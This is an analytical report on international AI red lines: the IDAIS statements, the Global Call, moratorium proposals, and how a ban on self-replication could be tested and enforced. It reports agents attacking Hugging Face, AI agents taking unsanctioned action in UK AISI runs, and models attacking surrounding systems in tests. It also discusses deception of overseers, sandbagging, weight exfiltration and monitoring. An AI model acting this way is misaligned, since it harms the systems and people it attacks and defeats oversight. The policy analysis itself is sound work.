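| Deception | A system able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines | How often is consistently; whether the system must intend to mislead | None |

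The list's red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception prohibit a capability, while the one on power seeking prohibits only actions. The deception line is also vague wherever the others are, because nobody can tell, for example, whether a system has misled its designers about power seeking until someone defines the term.

The word "assistance" makes the first line stricter than it looks. Read literally, the line forbids a software agent from copying itself onto a new server without human help, even if a company has approved the plan. The Global Call's organisers require only authorisation in their version, which is easier to reconcile with how companies run their computers.

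The red line on cyberattacks has become outdated fastest. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, July 2026) described frontier models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos as increasingly able to carry out cyberattacks on their own. A regulator who read the Beijing wording literally might have to ban such models, but one who wanted to allow them could argue that the likely losses weren't "serious", since the signatories didn't specify how large a loss had to be.

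The Beijing signatories were more specific about enforcement. They proposed that governments register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, and that developers be required to demonstrate that their systems won't cross the red lines. An international audit would check each country's rules, and a country that failed it could lose access to global markets. The audit would put real pressure on countries to comply, but the United States and China would have to let outsiders judge their laws, and neither has shown much willingness to do so.

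### Venice, Shanghai and the Global Call

The third dialogue, in Venice in September 2024, produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). A public good benefits everyone, whoever pays for it. The signatories wanted international arrangements for AI emergencies and research into ways of checking what developers and states claim about safety. They also wanted to require developers of frontier AI to show their national authorities that their systems will not cross red lines "such as those defined" in Beijing, as printed in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. They did not define any of the terms that the Beijing list had left open.

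The July 2025 Shanghai statement was about deception by AI systems. Its 32 signatories wrote that some systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and gave examples. They called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and checks. Two months later, the Global Call's signatories also asked for "clear and verifiable" red lines. Zeng, who had signed the first three IDAIS statements, isn't on the Shanghai list, but he did sign the Global Call.

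The organisers planned a fifth dialogue for early 2026. In March of that year their list of past meetings still ended with Shanghai.

Three of the Global Call's four examples of red lines on AI behaviour have close counterparts in the Beijing list. The fourth, on systems that people can't shut down, resembles the Oxford demand for rapid termination. None of the six examples on use comes from the dialogues. Chinese participants may have found it hard to sign a text against mass surveillance, or the scientists may have come to discuss catastrophes and loss of control and weren't thinking about surveillance. The published statements are consistent with both explanations.

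At least eight people signed both the Global Call and one or more of the dialogues' statements: Bengio, Russell, Yao, Zeng, Geoffrey Hinton, Xue Lan, Dan Hendrycks and Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI was also a partner in the first dialogue and later helped organise the Global Call.

The Chinese organisations BAAI and Z.ai gave no public reason for signing the Global Call, which contains no specific prohibitions. But BAAI's chairman and director and Z.ai's chief executive had endorsed specific prohibitions, including one on self-replication, when they signed the Beijing statement well before. This makes it less likely that the organisations' later signatures were an empty gesture, though an executive's personal signature isn't a promise about the company's products.

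### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government started a second process in April 2025, two months after the Paris summit. Tegmark told Euronews (2025) that the summit had left a "misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety" and that Singapore was clever to show otherwise.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) reached agreement by choosing an easier subject. It lists problems that researchers should work on and deliberately leaves out research on policy. A committee of eight, including Bengio, Russell, Xue and Zhang Ya-Qin, wrote a first draft and sent it to everyone attending. More than 100 people from 11 countries commented in writing and in person, and the writers revised the text several times to keep the points of broad agreement. The second edition followed the same method after a meeting in May 2026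 with participants from 13 countries. All four scientists who convened the first IDAIS meeting sat on its steering committee.

This method allows the inclusion of people who might refuse to sign a list of bans. Contributors to the 2026 edition include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, each in an individual capacity. An engineer can agree that the world needs better tests for dangerous capabilities without asking an employer to stop building anything. The text also stresses "areas of mutual interest", where a company loses little by sharing what it knows. It compares these with aviation safety, on which Boeing and Airbus work together although they compete for customers.

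Both editions treat red lines as a subject that still needs research. The 2025 edition lists "developing technical 'red lines' or risk thresholds" among the tasks for future research. A year later, Casper and Mindermann listed "defining clear, operationalizable red lines" for loss of control as a priority. Six members of the 2026 steering committee had signed the 2024 Beijing statement, so some of the people who named the red lines accepted two years later that nobody had yet made them usable.

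### The network of government institutes

Governments have their own forum for technical cooperation, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), which launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China was not a founder. The members described their institutes as technical organisations and the network as a way to begin a new phase of cooperation on AI safety. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, replacing the reference to safety with a description of testing.

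The network's members represent governments, so joining it is a diplomatic act, unlike attending a scientific meeting. The Singapore process allows officials from countries in the network to work on a text with Chinese state researchers, provided that everyone speaks only for themselves. The 2026 contributors include staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes and the EU's AI Office, alongside researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to China's industry ministry.

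### Why agreement is easier outside government

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes coordination, in which parties acknowledge shared views or agree to pursue the same goal separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. This distinction explains much of the dialogues' success. A joint statement on red lines is coordination, so the signatories don't have to open a laboratory or hand over data.

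Collaboration is riskier for a state. Some safety research also makes models more capable. For example, when companies trained chatbots on human ratings, the chatbots became both better behaved and more useful. Tests for biological or nuclear dangers can reveal national secrets, and a partner could hide a weakness in jointly built software. Rivals sometimes accept such risks when the benefit is clear. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because both sides wanted to avoid an accident and the early locks revealed little about the weapons.

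The scientists also know each other's work. American and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for Americans. People who have written papers together can discuss replication or deception without first having to agree on what the terms mean. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who attended the Beijing meeting, told reporters there was "remarkable agreement" on safety and red lines, according to Silicon UK.

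Ord's remark describes people who had travelled to a meeting on extreme risks, but most governments start from different worries. Chan's *China is scared of AI* argues that Chinese policymakers care more about political and social risks, such as chatbots that give the "wrong" answers about Taiwan or help to set off unrest. Chan goes too far when he writes that the founders of Chinese AI companies don't warn of existential danger, since Z.ai's founder signed the Beijing statement, which opens with such a warning. But his point about officials stands, and scientists who sign a statement in a personal capacity can't change what a ministry considers urgent.

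The gap extends beyond China. Before the UN's AI dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, the organisers consulted governments, companies, researchers and campaigners, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the others ranked safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

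Informal talks also suffer when relations between governments get worse. Olcott, Leahy and colleagues described unofficial meetings between Chinese and American think tanks and companies in September 2026 in *لماذا تختلف أمريكا والصين حول مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* ("Why do America and China differ on the risks of AI?"). Participants on both sides feared that very powerful systems might escape control, but said the technological rivalry made it harder to agree on rules. That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slowdown that would preserve America's lead over China. Xiao Qian, whose institute at Tsinghua took part in the talks, said the essay worried and disappointed Chinese experts because it suggested there was less room for cooperation than they had thought. The two governments had only just agreed to hold more official talks, according to The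 Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

### Have the statements changed policy?

Zhang Ya-Qin made the largest claim. After the Venice meeting, he said that many governments, "including China", had used the dialogues' statements as a reference when writing policies and regulations, but he didn't name a specific policy or regulation. The timing is compatible with his claim, because Chinese regulators first described AI escaping human control six months after the Beijing meeting. But they could also have taken the idea from the Bletchley summit, which China attended, or from scientists who advise them directly and also signed the statements.

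Chinese officials heard the proposal on the second day of the Beijing meeting and "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Their presence shows that the authorities permitted the meeting and wanted to hear the result, but officials can praise a proposal without intending to adopt it. A news report quoted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* was therefore too generous in interpreting their presence as "tacit official endorsement".

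The influence on other experts is much better documented. In March 2025 the World Economic Forum (2025) published an article proposing red lines on self-replication, breaking into computers and help with weapons of mass destruction, and credited the Beijing statement with exploring a similar idea. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) cites the same statement as a reason to think the two governments could find subjects to discuss. Washington and Beijing have since accepted only one red line, human control over nuclear weapons, which wasn't on the scientists' list.

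## On which red lines do supporters agree, and where do they part?

Supporters of red lines mostly agree that they are needed for weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation and harm to children. They agree much less on what a ban should say. They also disagree on whether human-rights abuses or catastrophes should come first, whether to ban uses or capabilities, and whether anything short of a halt is enough.

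### Six workshops and a closed room in London

In the six months after the launch, the Global Call's organisers held six workshops, one each in New York, London, Singapore and Delhi and two in Paris, according to the campaign's website, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*. The organisers list representatives from the EU, Britain, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada, Denmark and UNESCO, as well as researchers from AI companies. The list does not include the American or Chinese government.

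UNESCO's network of civil-society and academic groups on AI ethics also has a subgroup on international red lines. It studies past and present proposals and refines possible red lines at events in several countries. The subgroup gives campaigners a channel into a UN agency, though only governments can turn its suggestions into commitments.

The London workshop took place on 4 December 2025 as part of the seventh Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and the rule of law. About 140 people attended the conference, which The Future Society organised in partnership with the OECD and UNESCO. The red-lines session brought together 76 experts from 16 countries, including staff of AI safety institutes and frontier AI companies.

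The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes the participants as "curated groups of experts", so the organisers chose whom to invite. In small groups, participants named risks they thought nobody should ever permit, then discussed how to define and enforce a red line for each. They spoke under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The Future Society transcribed and anonymised the discussions and analysed them using a software platform.

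The Future Society warns that the resulting proposals "do not represent full consensus" but says they "gathered notable support". That could mean 60 of the 76 participants or 15, and anonymity makes it impossible to tell whether the supporters included the company staff. The participants were probably more sympathetic than experts in general, since people who think red lines are pointless have little reason to spend an afternoon drafting them. At least one participating group had already signed the Global Call, according to *The Athens Roundtable*.

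### Six domains or seven?

The campaign's website lists six domains of risk that came up at every workshop. The London session produced seven. The Future Society's shorter summary of the whole conference, *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026), gives five as examples.

| Domain | Campaign's six | London session's seven | Conference summary's five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Yes | Yes | Yes |
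| Offensive cyber capabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Yes | Yes, with military escalation | Yes |
| Mass manipulation | Yes | Yes, together with children's safety | Yes |
| Children's safety | Yes | Yes, together with manipulation | Not by name |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI control of critical infrastructure | No | Yes | Yes |
| Human rights and justice | No | Yes | No |

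The organisers write that the six domains "surfaced independently" and take this as a sign of possible convergence. The overlap is real, but "independently" is too strong, because the same campaign was behind every workshop and the Global Call directly shaped the London agenda. Participants who already know the campaign's examples are likely to name the same dangers.

Manipulation and children's safety, which appear to be late additions to the FAQ, are better evidence that the organisers were listening. Participants in London had discussed both in detail. The FAQ demands child-rights impact assessments because harms to children are "cumulative", a point also made in the London summary.

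Even in these domains, participants disagreed about what to prohibit. Some in London wanted strict bans to protect children, while others warned that broad restrictions could violate children's freedom of expression and stop them from learning to live with AI. On loss of control, participants discussed banning models from updating themselves while in use, controlling the hardware they run on, or communicating secretly with other systems. But they pointed out that AI systems already help to train other AI systems, so any limit on self-improvement would look arbitrary.

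Mass surveillance is one of the ten examples in the FAQ but isn't among the six domains. The organisers don't explain why. It may be because of how they chose the domains, since a subject raised at only five of the six workshops would have been left out. Human rights, which would naturally include surveillance, came up in London, so other workshops may have covered it less. Or officials may have found it easier to discuss pandemics than their own surveillance.

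Whatever the reason for the omission, a diplomat who saw only the six domains wouldn't know that the campaign had ever mentioned surveillance. The omission is also odd, given that UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation opposes surveillance.

### What existing rules cover

Many countries already have rules that touch on these domains, but few of the rules are binding. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, a working paper by Josephine Schwab and four colleagues, covers places that by its definition host no frontier developer, including Britain, Japan, India, Brazil, Kenya and the EU.

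Five researchers searched official sources between 8 June and 30 July 2026, using the same search terms for every jurisdiction. They worked from the original legal texts, used AI models to help extract much of the material, and asked outside experts to check the results. They recorded provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risks, testing models, prohibiting uses or capabilities (and monitoring for breaches), and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded when a completed search found nothing.

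The study found 101 relevant laws, guidelines, strategies and proposals. All of the 20 jurisdictions except Nigeria and South Africa had at least one provision on prohibitions or monitoring, though Chile's existed only in a bill. Across all four areas, only 22% of provisions were in binding law. The prohibitions restricted what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what AI systems can do.

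Existing rules cover the campaign's domains unevenly. A European code of practice covers loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction in some detail, but it binds only the companies that sign it. Brazil's binding rule on AI-generated election material applies to whoever distributes the material, not to the developer of the model that made it. The count omits lethal autonomous weapons because it excludes defence and national security.

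The count may also miss some bans on surveillance, because the researchers kept only provisions linked to general-purpose AI, and police can recognise faces with much narrower software. Schwab's co-author Caio Machado works for The Future Society, and the paper thanks the Global Call's two lead organisers. Those ties are a reason to read the paper's policy recommendations carefully, but they are unlikely to have distorted a count of published laws.

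### Present abuses or catastrophes first?

Groups that put human rights first start from harms that are already happening. In July 2026, two coalitions of Global South organisations, with 45 and 26 members, sent a joint statement to the UN's AI dialogue. They argued that AI had consolidated "neocolonial structures of development" and that a few American and Chinese companies controlled over 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*.

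The best argument for this order is that governments can act on evidence they already have. Someone arrested because of a faulty face match needs protection now, and existing human-rights law gives courts a basis for providing it. The regulators and inspectors who would enforce a ban on surveillance could later help enforce bans on less familiar dangers. A government that talks mainly about superintelligence can also look responsible while continuing to surveil its citizens.

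Supporters who put catastrophes first argue that some harms can't be undone. A court can free and compensate someone who was wrongly arrested, but it can't reverse an engineered pandemic. These supporters also deny that their concerns are about the distant future. At a conference in September 2026, Nick Moës of The Future Society and Adam Gleave of the research group FAR.AI discussed that summer's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to El Cronista's *UN*, they said the world had avoided a major catastrophe either by chance or because the models were pursuing narrow goals.

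That summer's incidents make the distinction between present and future harms less useful. An AI agent that breaks into a real company is a present harm, even if its victims are easier to compensate than a pandemic's. Several prominent supporters now address both kinds of harm. The Straits Times' *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI* reported that the UN's human-rights chief, Volker Türk, warned of "existential risks" and asked governments to base their response on human-rights law. The Elders, a group of former leaders, named mass surveillance and the risk of biological, chemical and nuclear catastrophe in the same declaration. Their chair, Juan Manuel Santos, had signed the Global Call.

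Both camps support protecting children. In July 2026 more than 50 organisations and experts asked governments for ten measures to make AI safe for children, according to Save the Children. Amnesty International joined them, although it isn't among the Global Call's signatories. Governments could therefore start by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, which hardly anyone would defend.

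Bans on surveillance and on help with bioweapons are logically compatible, but supporters conflict over diplomats' time and over what campaigners will trade away to get a deal. Rights groups have some reason to be suspicious, since human rights came up in London but didn't make the campaign's list of six.

### Ban the use or the capability?

Most legislatures ban uses of AI because they are accustomed to regulating what people and companies do. A country without a frontier developer can also enforce a use ban against its own police, employers and advertisers. Schwab and colleagues discuss the analyst Anton Leicht's argument that such countries should focus on how people deploy AI, because they can't force American developers to change their models.

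Officials usually have to wait until somebody breaks a use ban before they can act. A model acquires its capabilities in training, and every product built on it inherits them, so one rule for the developer could prevent thousands of later offences. Some dangers also arise without a malicious user. Schwab and colleagues cite 19 events, across ten test runs by UK AISI, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Nobody had chosen to misuse those agents, so a ban on misuse would not have applied, and a rule that began at release would have come too late.

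This choice matters a great deal for persuasion. The London participants discussed keeping a system off the market if it could change people's beliefs, or make them emotionally attached to it, on a scale that threatened many users' autonomy. The FAQ's narrower example applies only if somebody is also using the system to manipulate large populations. A highly persuasive AI tutor that helped teenagers give up smoking might break the first rule but not the second.

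The FAQ's version is better suited to a red line on persuasion, since the same skill can help or harm depending largely on how someone uses it. For self-replication, a capability ban makes more sense because the danger is that nobody is in charge. Cyberattacks are harder to classify. A tool that finds software flaws helps the people who repair them, but an agent with that skill can also cause damage that nobody asked for. Supporters of red lines will probably keep disagreeing about such tools.

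### Red lines or a halt?

Some campaigners want to stop development first and work out the rules later. According to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025), more than 800 people published a statement on 22 October 2025, a month after the Global Call, asking for a halt to the development of AI systems more intelligent than humans. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an American non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, described the statement as a call for a prohibition.

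Unlike the Global Call, the statement listed human extinction among the possible risks, as quoted by Turning Point USA, an American conservative group. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the former Irish president Mary Robinson signed both texts, so they evidently saw no contradiction between them. A ban on building superintelligence can itself be a red line on behaviour, though a much broader one than a ban on self-replication.

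*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026, combines the two approaches. Its backers would prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". They also want permanent limits on how companies design AI, including a ban on systems that can resist shutdown. By late November 2026, 908 individuals and 313 organisations had signed, about three times as many organisations as the Global Call had in July. The declaration also contains about thirty other demands, on subjects from monopolies to legal personhood for AI, so an organisation may have signed for reasons unrelated to superintelligence.

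The broadest demand came on 29 September 2026. More than 60 civil-society organisations and experts called for an immediate worldwide moratorium on developing, deploying and selling frontier AI. They defined it as advanced or autonomous models with "the potential to cause severe or widespread harm". Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) reproduces the statement, in which the signatories also ask investors to stop financing such models. The moratorium would last until governments and companies had met five conditions:

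- independent assessment and certification of models before release
- disclosure of safety spending, serious incidents and failed tests
- duties to prevent harm to people and the environment, backed by civil and criminal liability
- a ban on capabilities that nobody can reliably control, such as runaway self-improvement
- strict controls on AI in critical sectors, including health and finance

The fourth condition is a red line, so these groups want a halt first, with red lines among the conditions for ending it. Surprisingly, the demand to stop everything came largely from people concerned mainly with present harm, who work on digital rights, labour, racial justice and the environment. One of the groups, Media Rights Agenda, had endorsed the Global Call a year earlier.

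The best argument for a halt is that red lines take years to negotiate while companies go on building. Supporters of a moratorium point out that AI developers themselves now accept the need to slow down, yet speed up again after each warning. A halt would give negotiators time and protect people against dangerous capabilities that nobody has yet thought to list. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *A global moratorium is the only path to avoid AI apocalypse* treats a halt as the only option.

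Supporters of red lines reply that governments are much more likely to accept a few narrow bans than a moratorium. A health ministry that wants better diagnostic software can support a ban on self-replicating systems, but it would have to give up that software under a moratorium. In an interview with CIVICUS, Gabriel Wang of AI4NGO presented red lines as a way to prevent catastrophic misuse without stifling innovation. The organisers also call them the lowest common denominator on which rival states can agree.

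The moratorium would also be hard to draft. Negotiators would have to decide which models have the "potential" to cause severe harm, a test that could cover almost any capable system. Lifting the halt would require internationally agreed safety standards, which might take as long to negotiate as a treaty on red lines. On present evidence, narrow bans are the more realistic request. But if self-improving systems arrive before negotiations finish, supporters of a halt will have been right about the timing.

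The two camps overlap, and some supporters hold positions between them. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute defended red lines at a conference alongside the Global Call's organisers and rejected the idea that "unbridled" AI development is progress, according to Communications of the ACM. In July 2026, staff at leading AI companies asked governments to prepare the means to slow development if necessary, which would make a halt possible without starting one. They wanted tools that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at once, Fortune (2026) reported.

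### Two one-sentence bans

Two short drafts show where the agreement would break down.

The first is a red line on use: "No government or company may use AI for indiscriminate surveillance of people in public places."

The second is a red line on behaviour: "No one may develop or release an AI system that can copy itself to another computer without human authorisation."

None of the groups in the table has commented on these sentences. The answers are guesses based on their published positions and, for the Chinese organisations, on what they can safely say in public.

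| Group | Surveillance ban | Self-replication ban |
|---|---|---|
| Demos | Yes; it fits the think tank's work on digital rights | Probably; it signed the Global Call's warning about human control |
| Global Partners Digital | Only with a strict definition of "indiscriminate" | Probably, though its own list concerns people's rights |
| Beijing-AISI | Only if "indiscriminate" leaves existing police cameras alone | Yes; its dean signed a stricter version in 2024 |
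| Z.ai | The same as Beijing-AISI | Probably; its chief executive signed the same stricter version |
| Backers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | Probably; they defend liberty and privacy | As a minimum; their own text has no exception for authorisation |
| Moratorium signatories | Yes | Yes, but not as a substitute for a halt |

Supporters of the first ban would disagree about what "indiscriminate" means. Suppose a police force puts cameras in a railway station and compares every passenger's face with a list of wanted people. The police could say that this is targeted, because they are looking only for suspects. A rights group could reply that it is indiscriminate, because the cameras scan everyone. Beijing-AISI could sign if the ban followed the police's reading, while Global Partners Digital could sign if it followed the rights group's. Deleting the word would lose other supporters, because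 the ban might then stop police from using the same cameras to look for a missing child.

The difficult word in a red line on self-replication is "authorisation". *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* opposes designing systems that can self-replicate, even with a person's approval. A cloud company could hardly accept that, because it may want a software agent to start extra copies when demand rises. It could sign the draft above, since a manager's general permission might count as authorisation. A stricter version could require a named person to approve each copy. This would close the most obvious loophole and still let engineers copy models, but companies would lose much of the speed that makes such agents useful. The declaration's backers would still object that a system able to copy itself could ignore the rule.

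## Could a red line be checked, and would rivals keep it?

Testers could check a ban on self-replication reasonably well in models that developers hand over, but much less well in models that a state hides. Rivals are most likely to keep such a ban when both fear the consequences of breaking it and each can see the other complying. The company thresholds that the campaign cites as precedents are not very encouraging. In 2026 OpenAI reached one of its own thresholds and continued part of the work, while Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause.

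### Turning one sentence into a test

To apply the rule "no self-replication without human authorisation", negotiators would have to distinguish the copies that cloud companies make all day from the ones campaigners fear, which people can't switch off. A usable definition might be that a system replicates when it starts a copy that would keep running after its operator had shut down every machine on an approved list. A named person would sign the list, which would also set a maximum number of copies and an expiry date.

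Under this definition, an agent has replicated if it copies its model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, to an unlisted server abroad and starts the copy there. Opening a second session on its developer's servers does not count as replication, because the developer can end both sessions.

To detect the danger before it happened, regulators would also need a capability they could measure. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, defines autonomous replication very broadly. The model must be able to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that could spread widely without doing that much harm would not qualify. A narrower test could put the model in a sealed imitation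 of the internet and give it four tasks: obtain its own weights, gain access to another computer, start a copy there, and keep the copy running after testers shut down the original.

Testers could miss a model that crosses the threshold. Suppose the treaty forbids any model that completes all four jobs in at least 1% of attempts. If a model's true success rate is exactly 1% and testers make 100 independent attempts, there is a 37% chance that they see no successes (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times). They would need about 300 attempts to reduce that chance to 5%. Even 1% may be too high a threshold for a popular model. At that rate, if agents built on it tried to copy themselves 10,000 times, they would succeed about 100 times.

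The campaign's example also covers self-improvement, which would be harder to measure. OpenAI counts a model as critically dangerous if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months, it makes a generation's worth of progress possible in a fifth of the time needed in 2024. Anyone relying on the second measure would discover the acceleration months after it began.

The choice of tester matters because the company knows the model best but also has the most to lose from a bad result. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The company's leadership, overseen by a board committee, can reject them. A government institute would be more independent, but it would need the same access as the company's own testers, including a version of the model that rarely refuses requests and the best available tools, because a clever attacker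 might get round the refusals and would certainly use tools.

A failed test also needs a consequence. Under a red line, nobody could release the model or train it further, even if the developer offered to add safeguards. Negotiators would still have to decide whether the developer could keep the weights for research, because a thief could steal them.

### False alarms, missed cases and disputes

A badly built test can make a harmless model look dangerous. If the testers leave an administrator's password in an obvious place, a model may "escape" from the simulated network even though it could not get out of a well-defended data centre.

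Missed cases are more worrying. OpenAI treats the result of any single test as a minimum, because someone may later find a better way to bring out a model's abilities. A model might also do worse in a test than in real use, which is known as sandbagging. Tests also become less useful if their answers end up in a model's training data. OpenAI worried that this had happened when its Astra model scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Treaty inspectors would need a steady supply of new, secret tests, and the secrecy would make it harder for a suspicious government to check that the tests were fair.

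Developers can also monitor systems while they run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that continuously inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A treaty could usefully copy this default. The monitoring takes a lot of computing, though, roughly 20% of the amount used to run the models it watches.

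It also stops legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might interrupt long-running agents and tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Long-running agents that manage servers are the most likely to have a good reason to start copies. If a monitor raised one false alarm in every 10,000 tasks, a company running a million tasks a day would have to investigate 100 false alarms daily, and tired staff might start dismissing alarms without investigating them.

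Honest testers could still disagree. Suppose a regulator's team sees three successes in 300 attempts and the developer's team sees none. The regulator's result is exactly 1%, which breaks the rule, but both results could easily come from a model with a true success rate of 0.5%, which the rule allows. To keep each side from trusting the result it preferred, a treaty would have to fix the number of attempts in advance and specify who decides when two results conflict.

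### What companies promised in Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if nothing could keep its risks below the threshold (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024, in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents). The second, stronger promise is the closest the industry as a whole has come to a red line.

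The companies also agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached. But each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and carries out its own assessment. A company may also change its approach if it explains the change publicly, so it could move a threshold shortly before a model reached it and still comply with the text.

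Several signatories were slow even to publish their safety frameworks, which they had promised by the Paris summit of February 2025. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies. Six of the original sixteen signatories were not among them, including Z.ai, which also signed the Global Call.

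Another gap is self-replication, which OpenAI lists only as a "research category", meaning a danger it studies but has not yet set a threshold for. The organisers quote OpenAI's promise to halt development as a precedent, but that promise covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-improvement. The promise would not apply to a model that could copy itself unless the model also reached the critical level in one of those areas.

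### Did OpenAI halt?

OpenAI's rule on cyberattacks had its first real test in August 2026. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model is at the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not specified these safeguards when it wrote the rule. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

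On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in its Astra model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and let the rest continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, but the framework requires a halt.

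Eleven days later, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold, as were a significant number of Astra jobs that engineers were moving to more secure systems. Some training and testing of Astra continued because, OpenAI said, it already met the new requirements. The company had also paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, in response to its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Astra was not involved in that attack.

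OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI placed the model at the Critical level, judged the safeguards sufficient and announced that it would release the model soon. The most advanced cyber functions would at first be limited to a group of testers.

OpenAI can make a reasonable case that it kept the rule. The rule requires a halt only until the company has specified suitable safeguards, and OpenAI had new ones in place when it formally classified Astra. The delays were costly, and the safeguards seem to have improved. In tests designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Other tests tempted models to attack surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such attacks 56% of the time, and Astra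 never did.

The case against concerns the three weeks before the classification. OpenAI knew from 7 August that Astra might be at the Critical level, and its framework had asked for "extreme caution" even with models only forecast to reach that level. On 18 August it was still putting its new security requirements into effect while some of Astra's training continued. It was also still revising the framework in the month when the rule first applied, though it had expected to update it in advance. Most of the framework dated back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

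On balance, OpenAI kept its promise only on a lenient reading. Anyone who read "halt further development" on the campaign's website would have expected work on Astra to stop, but it only slowed. The loophole is the word "specified", because OpenAI decided which safeguards were enough and whether it had specified them. It described many individual measures in its announcements but did not publish a general Critical standard that outsiders could compare them against.

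The classification also depended on judgement. The definition refers to "many" well-defended systems but gives no number. OpenAI publicly described expert-led attacks on one browser and one operating system, in which Astra found unknown flaws and combined them into working exploits. OpenAI sensibly chose the more cautious classification. A government that wanted to clear its national champion could have concluded from the same evidence that two systems are not "many".

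OpenAI's rule would not be a red line even if the company had always followed it, because it allows work to resume once safeguards exist. The campaign's own cyber example is not much stricter. It forbids the "uncontrolled release" of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, so OpenAI could reply that it released Astra with controls.

### Why Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge

Anthropic's policy used to be the clearest example of a company promising to pause its own AI development. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that earlier versions included this promise and matched levels of capability with the protections needed to keep risk acceptable. Under the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if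 safety work falls behind. Anthropic removed the commitment on 24 February 2026.

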